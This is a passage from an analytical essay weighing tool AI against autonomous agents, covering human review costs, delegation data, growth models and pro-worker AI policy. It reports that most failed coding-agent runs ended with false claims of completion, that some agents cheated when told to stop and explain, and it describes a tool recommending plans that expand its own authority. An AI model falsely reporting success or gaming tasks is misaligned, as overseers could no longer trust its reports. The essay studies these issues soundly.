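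Gwern's argument is much stronger when a system can only get the information it needs by acting in the world, as with the robot arm or a laboratory experiment. Requiring a human to approve each attempt would then slow the learning as well as the work. Language models are a mixed case. They gained a great deal of ability by predicting a fixed body of text, which is how his "tool" learns, but developers then made them more useful with reinforcement learning and access to search engines and code.

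### Knowing when to stop

Gwern also offers what he calls a trivial proof that an agent can always match a tool. An agent can choose only to communicate, which makes it a tool. The agent will therefore perform as well as the tool where actions don't help, and can perform better where they do.

The proof assumes, as he acknowledges, that the agent has enough experience to learn when it should stop acting. That is a substantial assumption. An agent that can stop may still not do so, just as people with credit cards could spend as little as people without them but often spend more.

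Current agents do not reliably recognise when they should stop and report a problem. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, a 2026 survey, cites tests of ten models in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Of the 849 failed runs, 641 (75.5 per cent) ended with a message saying the work was complete. Many of Vaid's agents also cheated when their instructions were to stop and explain.

Agents sometimes stop on their own. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, though it may not have picked the right moments. Better training could bring agents closer to the proof's assumption. Until then, a tool has a practical advantage because its user doesn't need to rely on it to stop itself.

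### A tool that recommends its own promotion

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher who worked on AI risk at Oxford, described another route from tool to agent in *Tools want to become agents* (2014). Suppose somebody asks a very capable tool for the best plan to achieve a goal with the resources available. One of those resources is the tool itself, which is fast, clever and good at the problem. Armstrong argues that for almost any goal, the best plan would be to turn the tool into an agent with that goal. This step might not be explicit in the plan, which could instead involve copying the software into another design or arranging for people to consult the tool constantly and do whatever it recommends.

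For example, a retailer might ask its advisory software how to shorten the queue for customer service. The software could truthfully answer that most of the delay comes from staff approving small refunds, and that it could issue any refund under £50 itself. It could reach this answer just by ranking plans by how well they work, without any hidden wish for power.

A commenter on Armstrong's post objected that a tool told to do a finite task and then stop would not set up an agent that carries on, because this would disobey the instruction to stop. Armstrong replied that the tool can obey by suggesting a plan and stopping, and the plan can still be to turn it into an agent. He is right, but somebody still has to accept the suggestion. The retailer can forbid plans that widen the software's own authority, but will then get the second-best plan. Armstrong's argument thus depends, like Gwern's,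 on people being tempted to make the tool an agent because it would work better as one.

### How review limits speed

Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, gives the maximum gain from speeding up one part of a job. Let *h* be the share of the original time that human review takes, and let *s* be how many times faster AI makes everything else. Then:

speedup = 1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*)

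If human review takes 10 per cent of a job's original time and AI does the rest 20 times as fast, the whole job goes about 6.9 times as fast, or 1/(0.1 + 0.9/20). However fast the AI becomes, the job can't go more than 10 times as fast, because the review still takes a tenth of the original time. The ceiling of 6.7 in Licklider's example came from the same formula.

The formula also shows why dropping review becomes more tempting as AI improves. The table gives the speedup of the whole job when reviewing everything would take 10 per cent of the original time.

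| Speedup of the rest | Review everything | Review one in ten | Review nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 3.6 | 5.3 | 5.6 |
| 20 times | 6.9 | 18.2 | 22.2 |
| 100 times | 9.2 | 52.6 | 111.1 |

Dropping full human review makes a company about 1.6 times as fast if its AI works 5 times as fast as people, and about 12 times as fast if its AI works 100 times as fast. Faster AI therefore gives competitors that skip review a much larger lead over companies that keep it, even if reviewers work at the same speed as before.

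Reviewing only a sample recovers most of the speed. With a 20-fold speedup, a company that checks one output in ten is only about 18 per cent slower than one that checks nothing. Utah's acne pilot ends with this kind of check. Sampling is good at catching recurring mistakes. If the software makes the same mistake on 20 prescriptions, a random tenth will include at least one about 88 per cent of the time (1 − 0.9²⁰), and a physician who recognises the mistake can have it corrected everywhere. But a mistake that happens once has a 90 per cent chance of being missed, so sampling is poor protection against a single disastrous action.

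Gwern's main example is high-frequency trading, where firms compete to act within fractions of a second. If a person accounted for half of the delay in each decision, no improvement in the software could make the firm more than twice as fast. A firm that kept many people in the process therefore could not be profitable, which is part of his explanation for the Knight Capital disaster of 2012, when faulty software lost the firm more than $400 million in under an hour. Trading firms can still limit in advance how much a program may buy or what it may trade. These limits add almost no delay, and they are closer to Drexler's bounded tasks than to a person approving each order.

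At Anthropic, agents spend around 80 per cent of interactive session time waiting for a person, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic says its workforce has been getting older*. An infinitely fast model would therefore make a session only 1.25 times as fast, whereas removing the waiting would make it five times as fast. But employees run other sessions while one waits, so output per person can rise much further than the speed of any single session.

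The limit is then how much a person can read. By August 2026, interactive agents at Anthropic worked six hours for every hour an employee worked, as Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*. Even non-technical staff would need half the working week to read everything their agents produced, and the whole week if each agent's output doubled. So employees build ways to monitor the agents instead of reading everything, a practical form of sampling.

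### Whether the reviewer improves the answer

The delay is worthwhile if the reviewer improves the result. The largest body of evidence on this comes from experiments that compare people alone, AI alone, and people working with AI. In 2024, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined 370 results from 106 such experiments, most of which used older kinds of AI. They repeated the analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (2026). They express each difference as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores.

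| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Person with AI, compared with person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Person with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

At +0.53, an average person with AI would do better than about 70 per cent of people without it. The Swedish mammography trial also compared people with AI to people without it. The second row is the relevant one for a company deciding whether to keep a human reviewer. On average, the stronger of the person and the AI did better alone than the two did together.

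Whether people and AI do better together depends greatly on which one is stronger. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that in the 2024 data, combinations did better than either partner alone where people outperformed the AI (+0.46), but worse than the AI alone where the AI outperformed people (−0.54).

An invented example shows how a competent reviewer can lower the quality of good work. A reviewer checks an AI's answers to 100 yes-or-no questions, overruling 60 per cent of the wrong answers and 10 per cent of the right ones. If the AI gets 70 right, the reviewer fixes 18 and spoils 7, for a total of 81. If the AI gets 90 right, the reviewer fixes 6 and spoils 9, for a total of 87. With an AI that gets 99 right, the total falls to about 90. In general, the reviewer helps only while

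(1 − *a*) × *c* > *a* × *f*

where *a* is the AI's accuracy, *c* is the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and *f* is the share of its right answers that the reviewer wrongly overrules. At 99 per cent accuracy, the reviewer has to be 99 times as likely to overrule a wrong answer as a right one. A reviewer who shares the AI's blind spots adds little, as *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) explains.

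The averages have serious limits as a guide to review. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the loss in the 2024 analysis did not appear when the team looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023. Combinations also did better at creating content than at making decisions. The loss in the newer analysis rests on only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experiments tested the AI alone, and results varied widely between experiments. AI agents found the studies and extracted the numbers, with only small checks by people. Comparing the combination with whichever partner scored higher also favours a partner that got lucky, which biases the result slightly against the combination.

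More important, these experiments mostly measure average performance, which barely reflects the benefit of preventing a rare, serious error. A reviewer who makes a hundred ordinary answers slightly worse might still be worth having if they would stop the one that empties a bank account.

Vaccaro and colleagues found that people and AI worked together better when they divided the labour, though this was an association and may have other causes. The finding suggests that putting a "human in the loop" is often a poor use of the human. Someone who sets the aim and handles the parts that AI does badly may contribute more than someone who approves a finished answer.

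### Chess

Gwern describes how the human role shrank in advanced chess, where players use chess programs during the game. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the software to catch blunders. Through the late 1990s and early 2000s, players below grandmaster level left most of the play to the programs but still won games by choosing well among the suggested moves. From around 2007, more and more victories came from human mistakes that the opposing program could exploit, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. People were left mainly with preparation, such as looking for new opening moves.

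By Gwern's account, teams of a human and a program beat either one alone for a while but not later, as we would expect from the arithmetic for the invented reviewer. Gwern gives no tournament results, so the dates are approximate. Chess is also unusually easy to play without people, because the rules never change, a program can play millions of practice games, and winning is already defined. A hospital has to decide whether a longer life with more pain is an improvement, however good its program is. The chess history is therefore a good guide to checking work when everyone agrees on its aim, but it doesn't help much with choosing the aim.

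### How much people delegate

Usage data show people handing more work to AI, though unevenly. In September 2025, three-quarters of companies working with Claude used it for "full task delegation", according to Semafor's *Anthropic report shows scale of AI threat to jobs* (2025). Conversations in the chat app were more collaborative. Anthropic classed 53 per cent of them as augmentation in February 2026, up from 52 per cent the previous November, according to PPC Land.

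Claude Code asks the user to approve every action by default, but users can choose to approve everything automatically. In Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, newer users did this in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did it in more than 40 per cent. By Karnofsky's test, they were turning a tool into an agent without any change to the model.

The same people interrupted Claude more often as they gained experience, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for beginners. (A turn is the stretch of work between one human message and the next stop.) Anthropic takes this to mean that experienced users monitor the agent and step in when something goes wrong, and argues that people can oversee an agent effectively without approving each action, as long as they can intervene. That is plausible for software on a developer's own computer, where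 most mistakes are easy to undo, but less so for actions that take effect before anyone can interrupt them.

Agents still rarely worked for long without a person. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. This growth was smooth, without jumps when new models came out, so better models alone do not explain it. Anthropic suggests that growing trust, more ambitious projects and product improvements all contributed.

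Among programs that businesses built on Claude, 73 per cent of actions appeared to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible. But people were involved in a smaller share of actions on complex tasks (67 per cent) than on the simplest ones (87 per cent), even though complex work is harder to follow. This is partly because a long task has too many steps for a person to approve each one.

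The design of a product also influences how much people delegate. In Anthropic's June 2026 data, a typical chat that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of discussion, while a typical Claude Code session that produced one contained a single human prompt. Most of the overall difference in autonomy between the products came from people delegating more of the same tasks to Claude Code, and a difference remained when both products ran on the same model. A developer could therefore do a good deal to encourage collaboration through its interface, provided that customers did not leave for a product that required less input.

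Higher-paid work stayed more collaborative. Conversations about tasks from the best-paid third of occupations had 1.53 times as many turns as those from the worst-paid third, and Claude also produced more in each turn. Longer exchanges may help on difficult work. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half* reports that Anthropic used data from November 2025 to estimate the task length at which Claude's success rate fell to 50 per cent. This was about 3.5 hours when other software called the model and about 19 hours in chat. Anthropic attributes the difference to users correcting Claude, but chat users may also have brought it different tasks, and Claude itself judged which attempts succeeded.

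All these figures come from a company that sells both kinds of product, and Claude did much of the classification. They are good evidence that many people will give up step-by-step approval for convenience, whether or not a competitor is close behind, but much weaker evidence that the resulting work is better. Engineers at Anthropic produced about five times as many code changes in mid-2026 as six months earlier, but NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic* reports that the researchers note more code is not necessarily better.

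### When errors cost more than delay

A company should pay for human review when the review costs less than the mistakes it prevents. Suppose an agent paying invoices makes a serious error once in 1,000 payments, the average error costs £50,000, and a reviewer would catch 80 per cent of these errors. Review then saves an average of £40 per payment. If the reviewer's time costs £10 per payment, the company should keep the reviewer even if a competitor pays invoices faster without one. If the agent improves to one error in 10,000 payments, review saves only £4 per payment, and the company would be better off without it.

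In medicine, mistakes often do more harm than delay. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor cite a prediction program that missed two-thirds of cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors could still find the patients it missed because the program only gave warnings. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that safety concerns like this slow the adoption of AI wherever the stakes are high.

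Review is harder to justify when nobody can tell good work from bad. The Straits Times' *How can we tell good AI from bad?* suggests that the most troublesome cases are those in which mistakes are both expensive and hard to spot, such as an engineering calculation that looks fine but leads to a building collapsing in the first storm. The invoice company's reviewer was worth £40 a payment because they caught four errors in five. With the same losses at stake, a reviewer who caught one in twenty would be worth £2.50 a payment.

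The company must also bear the cost of the mistake. Liability law can make it compensate the people it harms, which gives it a financial reason to be careful. Legal rules can also forbid delegation outright. Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026) lists legal constraints and human verification among the reasons people use AI for fewer tasks than it could do. Earlier researchers rated authorising drug refills, for example, as fully within a language model's reach.

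These protections can weaken. A company may keep a reviewer mainly to sign the form, which may satisfy an insurer without catching errors. Legislators can also change the rules, as Utah did for acne cream. Liability offers little protection against a disaster so large that the responsible company could never pay for it.

### Slow organisations and open-ended work

Another reply to Gwern is that the speed of the AI may matter less than the speed of the processes around it. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to transform society and its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they think the speed of the transformation will depend on how quickly people and organisations change. Even if AI speeds up drug discovery, for example, companies still have to run clinical trials that take years.

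Amdahl's law provides a good argument for tools. If a new drug takes ten years, one for discovery and nine for trials and approval, a tool that makes discovery 10 times as fast cuts the total to 9.1 years. An agent that makes discovery instantaneous cuts the total to 9 years, so patients get the drug only about five weeks sooner than they would with the tool.

Kapoor and colleagues would start with bottlenecks like these trials, and they ask how regulators could make testing faster without making it less safe. If regulators succeeded, a larger share of the total time would depend on the AI, so the difference between the agent and the tool would grow.

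They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended ones. In July 2026, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* described a test based on two unpublished research projects. For each project, an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 received the human team's starting point and had six days to write its own paper. The human authors scored one of the agent's papers 2 and the other 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, complaining of bizarre experiments, no new contribution and prose that hid what the agent had done.

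Two papers are a small sample, and reviewers who had worked on the same questions knew an agent had written them. Anthropic has also released stronger models since. But the result is consistent with the agents' successes with Navier–Stokes and TasteVal, where a computer could check or score the answers. In open-ended work, a person who notices on the first day that an experiment makes no sense saves the other five days. Removing that person would speed up the process but make the paper worse, so a competitor would gain little by doing it.

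This protects human judgement only while the difference in performance lasts, and Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their tests as models improve. Slow organisations are also only a temporary obstacle. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), which drew on interviews at 58 companies, reported that the most valuable uses of AI often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around it. An old company may need years to do that, but a new one can organise itself around agents from the start, forcing older competitors to change faster than they would have chosen to.

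## The economic stakes: growth, wages and the direction of invention

If agents let one company outpace another, a country that uses them freely should outgrow a country that keeps to tools. The size of that advantage matters to the race objection because a cautious country would give it up. In *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Tobias Sytsma (2025) estimates the advantage by simulating two economies from 2025 to 2045. In Tool World, AI only makes human researchers more productive. In Agent World, AI agents join the workforce and the laboratories, and their numbers grow with computing power. Sytsma intends the two worlds as extremes, not forecasts.

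### Two production equations

Both worlds start with the same output, capital, population and technology. In Tool World, yearly output *Y* is

*Y* = *K*ᵅ (*A* × *L*)¹⁻ᵅ

where *K* is the stock of physical capital, such as machines and buildings, *L* is the number of human workers, and *A* is the level of technology, meaning the accumulated knowledge that makes each worker more productive. The exponent α is capital's share of output, which Sytsma sets at 0.35. Agent World's equation adds the agents to the human workers:

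*Y* = *K*ᵅ (*A* × (*L* + *ωN*))¹⁻ᵅ

Here *N* is the number of agents and *ω* is how many people's work each one does, from 1 to 10. If a country with 100 million workers adds 50 million agents that each do the work of two people, its effective workforce doubles and output rises by about 57 per cent, even without new factories (2⁰·⁶⁵ ≈ 1.57).

The number of agents depends on the stock of computing hardware and on how many agents each unit of hardware can run. Each simulated economy spends between 0.3 and 10 per cent of its output on hardware, whose price falls by 15 per cent a year. From some point between 2026 and 2030, agents can also help to replicate themselves, which Sytsma represents by letting each unit run more agents as the price falls. In the most favourable case, by 2045 the same money buys about 26 times as much hardware and each unit runs about 26 times as many agents, so a given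 budget supports more than 600 times as many agents. The human population grows by 0.5 to 0.7 per cent a year in both worlds.

Technology improves only through research. As Sytsma explains the relationship, it amounts to

growth rate of *A* = λ*R*ᵝ*A*⁻ᵠ

where *R* is research effort, measured in human researchers, and λ is a constant chosen so that technology starts out growing at about 0.9 per cent a year. The exponent β is 1, so twice the effort gives twice the growth. The exponent φ, about 0.45, represents how much harder new ideas become to find as old ones accumulate. When knowledge doubles, the same researchers produce growth only 73 per cent as fast as before, and it takes 37 per cent more of them to make up the difference.

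RAND's printed equation sets the yearly increase in *A* (not its growth rate) equal to λ*R*ᵝ*A*ᵠ, with a positive exponent on *A*. That does not fit Sytsma's explanation, in which a positive φ means diminishing returns and a φ of zero gives Paul Romer's 1990 growth model, where steady research produces steady growth. The discrepancy probably matters little to the results, because dividing the printed version by *A* still gives growth that slows as knowledge builds up, with an exponent of −0.55 instead of −0.45. Sytsma also lets φ shift slightly as agents take over research. A shift that raises growth in one version lowers it in the other, but the simulations allow equal shifts both ways.

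The two worlds also differ in what counts as research effort. A researcher in Tool World counts as between 1.1 and 1.9 researchers, depending on how good the tools are. Agent World adds agent researchers to the human ones, and each agent counts as between 1 and 20 people. (Sytsma's main text puts the upper limit at 10, but the table of settings and the appendix give 20.)

### What 1,000 simulations found

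Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times, drawing a new combination of the uncertain settings each time.

| | No AI | Tool World | Agent World |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean growth per year | 1.8 per cent | 2.0 per cent | 5.8 per cent |
| Median growth per year | 1.8 per cent | 2.0 per cent | 4.6 per cent |
| Mean output in 2045 (no AI = 1) | 1 | 1.03 | 3.68 |

The median gap in growth between the two worlds is 2.6 percentage points a year. By 2045, Agent World's economy is on average about 3.6 times the size of Tool World's, but a few runs in which output explodes raise this average considerably. Growing at 5.8 per cent instead of 2.0 per cent for 20 years makes an economy only 2.1 times as large. The median rates make it about 1.7 times as large, which is a better guide to a typical run and still a very large gain for a government to give up.

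Tool World comes out ahead in about 2 per cent of runs, by around 0.1 percentage points a year. In these runs, the agents are inefficient and short of computing power. Judging from the equations, this is probably because human researchers in Agent World get no boost from using AI themselves, so they work unaided when agents are scarce. A real country would presumably keep its tools when it acquired agents, so these runs are a weak argument for tools.

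Sytsma also finds a threshold. When agents make up less than a quarter of the research workforce, Agent World grows only slightly faster than Tool World. When they make up at least 90 per cent, its growth rate in 2045 is far higher, though different parts of the report put the gap at more than 15, 25 or 30 percentage points. Sytsma attributes the threshold to discoveries getting harder until there are enough agents to overcome the difficulty, which happens after about 2040 in these runs. If so, a country that introduced agents cautiously would gain little extra growth, which would count against Karnofsky's plan of extending autonomy a step at a time.

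I would not put much weight on the threshold, though, because a percentage share is a misleading scale here.

With one agent for every human researcher, agents make up 50 per cent of the total; with nine they make up 90 per cent, and with 99, 99 per cent. Going from 10 to 50 per cent takes less than one extra agent per person, while going from 50 to 90 per cent takes eight, and the top group has no upper limit on agents per person. The runs in that group also reached it because their settings made agents cheap and plentiful, which would put agents in offices and factories as well as laboratories. Comparing them with the other runs therefore does not show what would happen to a country that had cheap agents and chose to use fewer of them.

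### How much of the gap is assumed

Sytsma says the overall result is unsurprising, because Tool World's growth depends by definition on its human population and Agent World's does not. Agent World's agents are also safe and do what people want. Workers who lose their jobs in the move to an agent economy find other productive roles or enjoy their leisure, and nobody riots or votes to stop the change.

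The limits on tools matter just as much. Their boost to research stays fixed throughout each run, so the tools of 2045 are no better than those of 2025, while the agents multiply. Even the best tools can raise technology growth only from 0.9 to about 1.7 per cent a year. The tools also directly help only researchers. A nurse or an accountant in Tool World benefits from their discoveries but not from using AI at work. Real tools do help workers outside research, including the radiologists in the Swedish screening trial.

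Agent World has no job that only a person can do. Sytsma cites studies suggesting that current AI complements human workers instead of replacing them. If that continued, the supply of people would limit Agent World too, much as human review limits a single job under Amdahl's law.

In the simulations, the gap depends most on how many agents a unit of computing power can run. Sytsma calls the range for this number highly speculative, and the top is 1,000 times the bottom. The simulations are therefore good evidence that agents could be worth a great deal if they were safe and could do any job, but poor evidence of how much they would be worth.

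Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT and a Nobel laureate, expects far less from AI of any kind. According to Business Today's *AI won't take your job anytime soon*, he estimates that AI will add about 1.5 per cent to GDP over ten years, which is close to the pace of Sytsma's Tool World. He told Fortune (2026) that huge gains from automation would require something close to AGI, which Sytsma's Agent World assumes. Acemoglu's estimate assumes that AI can automate only simple office and cognitive tasks, but agents can already finish a skilled programmer's day of work. Still, he says that most companies using AI aren't seeing real gains, so rapid progress in the models has yet to produce anything like Agent World's growth.

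### The price of forgoing agents

Sytsma estimates that Tool World's other benefits, such as safety, would have to be worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times a year's GDP to make up for its lower output. This is a single total for the whole period to 2045. The figure depends on how much a government dislikes risk. A very cautious government gives little weight to the few runs in which output explodes, so it would accept 1.2 years of GDP in exchange for giving up agents, while a less cautious one would want 2.8.

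Sytsma considers this a low bar when the alternative might be human extinction. The bar is low partly because the calculation stops in 2045 and discounts future output at 8 per cent a year, so a dollar in 2045 counts as 21 cents. If the growth gap continued after 2045, the price would be 2.4 to 7.7 times a year's GDP.

In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones calculates that avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth about $100,000 to an average American, or slightly more than a year's GDP per person. On that basis, Sytsma's price is equivalent to a risk of roughly 1 to 3 per cent that AI kills everybody, or 2 to 7 per cent on the longer horizon. A government that thought agents added more risk than that should prefer tools, even if it accepted every assumption in Agent World's favour. The comparison is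 rough because the two economists' models differ in many ways.

Sytsma also estimates that if agents could replicate themselves one year sooner, the gain would be worth about 60 per cent of a year's GDP in the median run. The method moves the whole path of output forward a year, so the estimate includes some ordinary growth. By this method, an economy growing at 2 per cent with no agents would show a gain of about 20 per cent. The remainder would still give a government that had decided to build agents a strong reason to hurry.

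### Growth against extinction

Jones had already examined the trade-off between growth and survival in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; journal version 2024). He imagines an AI that makes people 10 per cent richer every year but also has a 1 per cent chance each year of killing everyone, and asks how long people should keep it running.

His rule is to continue as long as

*v* < *g*/*δ*

where *g* is the growth rate, *δ* is the hazard rate, and *v* is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Americans' willingness to pay for safety implies that a year of life is worth about $250,000, and they consume about $40,000 each, so *v* is about 6. With *g*/*δ* at 10, people should switch the AI on. As they get richer, they have more to lose and less use for extra money, so *v* rises. When it reaches 10, they should switch the AI off.

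How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists represent as γ. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same satisfaction, however rich people already are, and consumption would have to rise 55-fold before *v* reached 10. That would take 40 years and carry a 1-in-3 risk of extinction. If γ is 2, satisfaction has a ceiling, and people should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57 per cent richer and have run a 4 per cent risk of extinction. At a hazard rate of 2 per cent, *g*/*δ* is only 5, and they should never start. Jones says that he made up both hazard rates.

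His second model replaces the yearly hazard with a single gamble at the start. The table shows the largest chance of extinction worth accepting when the alternative is an ordinary future in which consumption grows by 2 per cent a year and people live to 100 on average.

| γ | 10 per cent growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10 per cent growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0 per cent | 93.4 per cent | 57.2 per cent |
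| 2 | 4.9 per cent | 7.1 per cent | 29.0 per cent |
| 3 | 1.9 per cent | 2.6 per cent | 26.5 per cent |

With γ at 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk, because satisfaction is already fairly close to its ceiling. Longer lives justify a much larger risk, because halving the death rate doubles life expectancy to 200 years, and extra years of life don't lose value the way extra consumption does.

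The case for tools therefore depends heavily on medicine. Jones compares advanced AI with a future in which death rates never improve. Suppose instead that tools could also halve the death rate, but left growth at 2 per cent. Under his formula, with γ at 2, the faster growth would then justify a risk of only about 4 per cent, instead of 29 per cent. If tools achieved half of that improvement, the acceptable risk would be about 18 per cent. A forum post on Jones's model, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, similarly argues that allowing for some growth without advanced AI weakens the case for accepting a high risk.

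Caring more about future generations can lower or raise Jones's limit for infinite wealth. If people give the distant future nearly as much weight as the present, they have more to lose from extinction, and the limit falls from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent (with γ at 2). But if AI would also halve the death rate, the limit rises to 91 per cent, because so many future people would benefit from the longer lives. This wide range is a reason to distrust any single figure. Jones also notes that many people consider a 10 per cent chance of extinction worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of the population, a difference his models leave out.

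He also points out that it may be best to delay AI while researchers make it safer. In the 2025 paper, he finds that spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year on reducing the risk is justified in most of the cases he considers, even if people place no value on future generations.

### The Turing trap

Sytsma and Jones both measure AI's economic benefit by total output or average consumption, which leaves out who receives it. In *The Turing Trap* (2022), the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson argues that who benefits depends on whether AI replaces people or augments them. The title refers to Alan Turing's 1950 proposal to test whether a machine's answers could pass for a person's. Many researchers have since made matching human performance their goal, and Brynjolfsson thinks an excessive focus on it leads society into a trap.

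In the trap Brynjolfsson describes, workers lose bargaining power. If a radiologist and an AI system find more cancers together than either could alone, she can ask for a share of the gain because the hospital still needs her. If the software can read the scans by itself, the hospital can do without her, and the software's owner can set the price. Brynjolfsson adds that these workers lose political power as well as pay, and come to depend on whoever controls the technology. Higher taxes on the owners could make up for the lost income, but only if the workers still had enough influence to get the taxes passed.

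He also claims that augmentation ultimately creates far more value, because it leads to new capabilities, products and services. AlphaFold, for example, is powerful because it does something people can't. But the general claim is hard to reconcile with Sytsma's model, in which most of the effect comes from the sheer number of workers. A billion extra workers would produce a great deal even if none of them did anything new. Agents can also do more than imitate people, as OpenAI's 10,000 agents showed with the Navier–Stokes proof.

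Brynjolfsson's argument about incentives does not depend on that claim. He thinks technologists, executives and policymakers currently have too much reason to automate. Technologists tend to measure progress by comparing models with people. TasteVal, for instance, scored models against human experts, so a model's ability to make those experts better would not have raised its score.

An executive can have an incentive to replace workers even when helping them would create more value. In an invented example, software that helps an insurer's claims staff would create £100,000 a year in value, but the staff could win £40,000 of that in higher pay, leaving the insurer £60,000. Software that replaces the staff would create only £80,000 a year, even after counting what they earn in their next jobs, but the insurer would keep all of it. The insurer therefore replaces them, and society is £20,000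 a year worse off than if the insurer had helped them.

Policymakers can tilt the choice further through taxes. Suppose a clerk is paid £40,000 a year and software to do the same job costs £42,000. If the employer pays a 10 per cent tax on wages, the clerk costs £44,000, so the company buys the software even though the clerk would be cheaper without the tax.

### Pro-worker AI

Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson make the fullest case for changing these incentives in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (2026). They distinguish five kinds of technological change and argue that only one, technology that creates new tasks, is unambiguously good for workers. New tasks call for new expertise, which makes the people who have it more valuable. The other kinds have mixed effects. For example, software that let nurses make diagnoses that once required a doctor would make nurses more valuable and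 doctors less so.

"Pro-worker AI" does not mean the same as "tool". A tool can eliminate jobs if it lets one radiologist do the work of two, and an agent can create new tasks, such as monitoring the agent. Even so, advocates of both pro-worker AI and tools object to the pursuit of AGI. At a panel reported by MIT Sloan, Acemoglu called the ambition to build AGI "the enemy of pro-worker AI". According to a Brookings summary (2026), much current effort goes into automating tasks and building AGI-like capabilities, and less goes into tools for workers.

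Acemoglu and colleagues argue that market failures explain why companies aren't already buying pro-worker tools, even though more productive workers make more money for their employers. They give several reasons for these failures, including the misaligned incentives of companies and developers, the tendency of technology to continue along its existing path, and an ideology that favours automation. Acemoglu describes another failure of this kind in a separate essay, reported in ETV Bharat's *AI Discussion Should Focus On 'Pro-worker' Systems To Avoid Widening Inequality* (2026). Developers build automation because they expect businesses to want it, and businesses plan around automation because they expect developers to offer nothing else. Both expectations then prove correct, even if both sides would have done better with something else.

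Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson consider nine policies, including reforming the tax code, enforcing competition law, investing in AI for health care and education, and giving workers intellectual property rights over their expertise. In his essay, Acemoglu also wants demonstrations that pro-worker tools succeed, which would help with the problem of expectations. In *Managing AI's Economic Future* (2025), Sytsma suggests some similar measures, proposing that governments manage automation through taxes, labour organisations and professional standards, without necessarily adding new restrictions.

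If these economists are right, the race objection is overstated in one respect. Gwern argues that agents will win because they do a better job, but some may be winning because the tax system subsidises them or because they weaken the staff's bargaining position. Governments could remove these incentives without asking any company to sacrifice profits for safety. Companies would still be under pressure to use agents where they really are faster or cheaper.

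### Whether anyone can steer invention

The economist Joshua Gans doubts that anybody knows what pro-worker AI is, including the people who propose it. He says he also wants technology to make incomes more equal, but he does not think the 2026 paper gives a usable definition.

The Swedish mammography software shows why this is difficult. It helped radiologists find more cancers, which makes their work more valuable. It also reduced their reading workload, so a hospital needs fewer of them for the same number of scans. Radiologists may gain overall if hospitals respond by screening more women, but some may lose their jobs if budgets are fixed. An official deciding whether to subsidise the software would have to predict what hospitals would do with it, and could learn little about that from the software's design.

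*The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026), a post from the think tank AEI, takes the objection further, arguing that a technology's effects on jobs are unpredictable because they result from millions of decisions by businesses and entrepreneurs, which no plan in Washington can direct. This is a strong argument against having officials pick products, but a much weaker one against tax reform. A tax system that favours automation already steers invention, and a government doesn't have to predict anything to stop taxing a clerk more heavily than the software that would replace her.

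Many economists think some steering is worth attempting. In July 2026, Brynjolfsson and three others organised the statement *We Must Act Now* (2026), which warned that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. The signatories called for incentives and institutions to "steer AI in a direction that complements humans and benefits society", as quoted by the MIT Stone Center, whose directors, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, all signed. Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) reported nearly 2,000 signatures within days, from economists as far apart politically as Paul Krugman and Tyler Cowen. The statement drew such broad support partly because it is short and leaves open which policies to use.

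The evidence on jobs so far does not clearly favour either side. In August 2026, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab reported no widespread displacement of workers, but said the employment gap among young workers that it attributes to AI had widened to 19 per cent. Young people may be losing the chance to gain expertise before anybody has built the tools that would make that expertise more valuable.

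Acemoglu and Gans argued about control more directly in October, in an exchange collected in Gans (2026), *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*. As Gans describes it, Acemoglu wants to confine the use of AI to safe domains. Gans objects that this would stop people from experimenting and leave discovery to a privileged few. He says most of today's uses of AI would never have been allowed under such limits. He would rather deal with problems as they appear, as societies do with flawed people. That approach is reasonable for mistakes that somebody can notice and undo, like a bad acne prescription. It offers no protection against the disasters in Jones's models, because nobody would survive to learn from them.

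Acemoglu also argues that if AI will change society as much as its developers claim, democratic institutions should decide its direction. He is not convinced by the counterargument that competition between laboratories, and perhaps between the United States and China, will discipline developers enough. Competition does discipline developers, but it pushes them towards whatever their customers will pay for and their rivals might build first.

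## How competition penalises restraint: the race models

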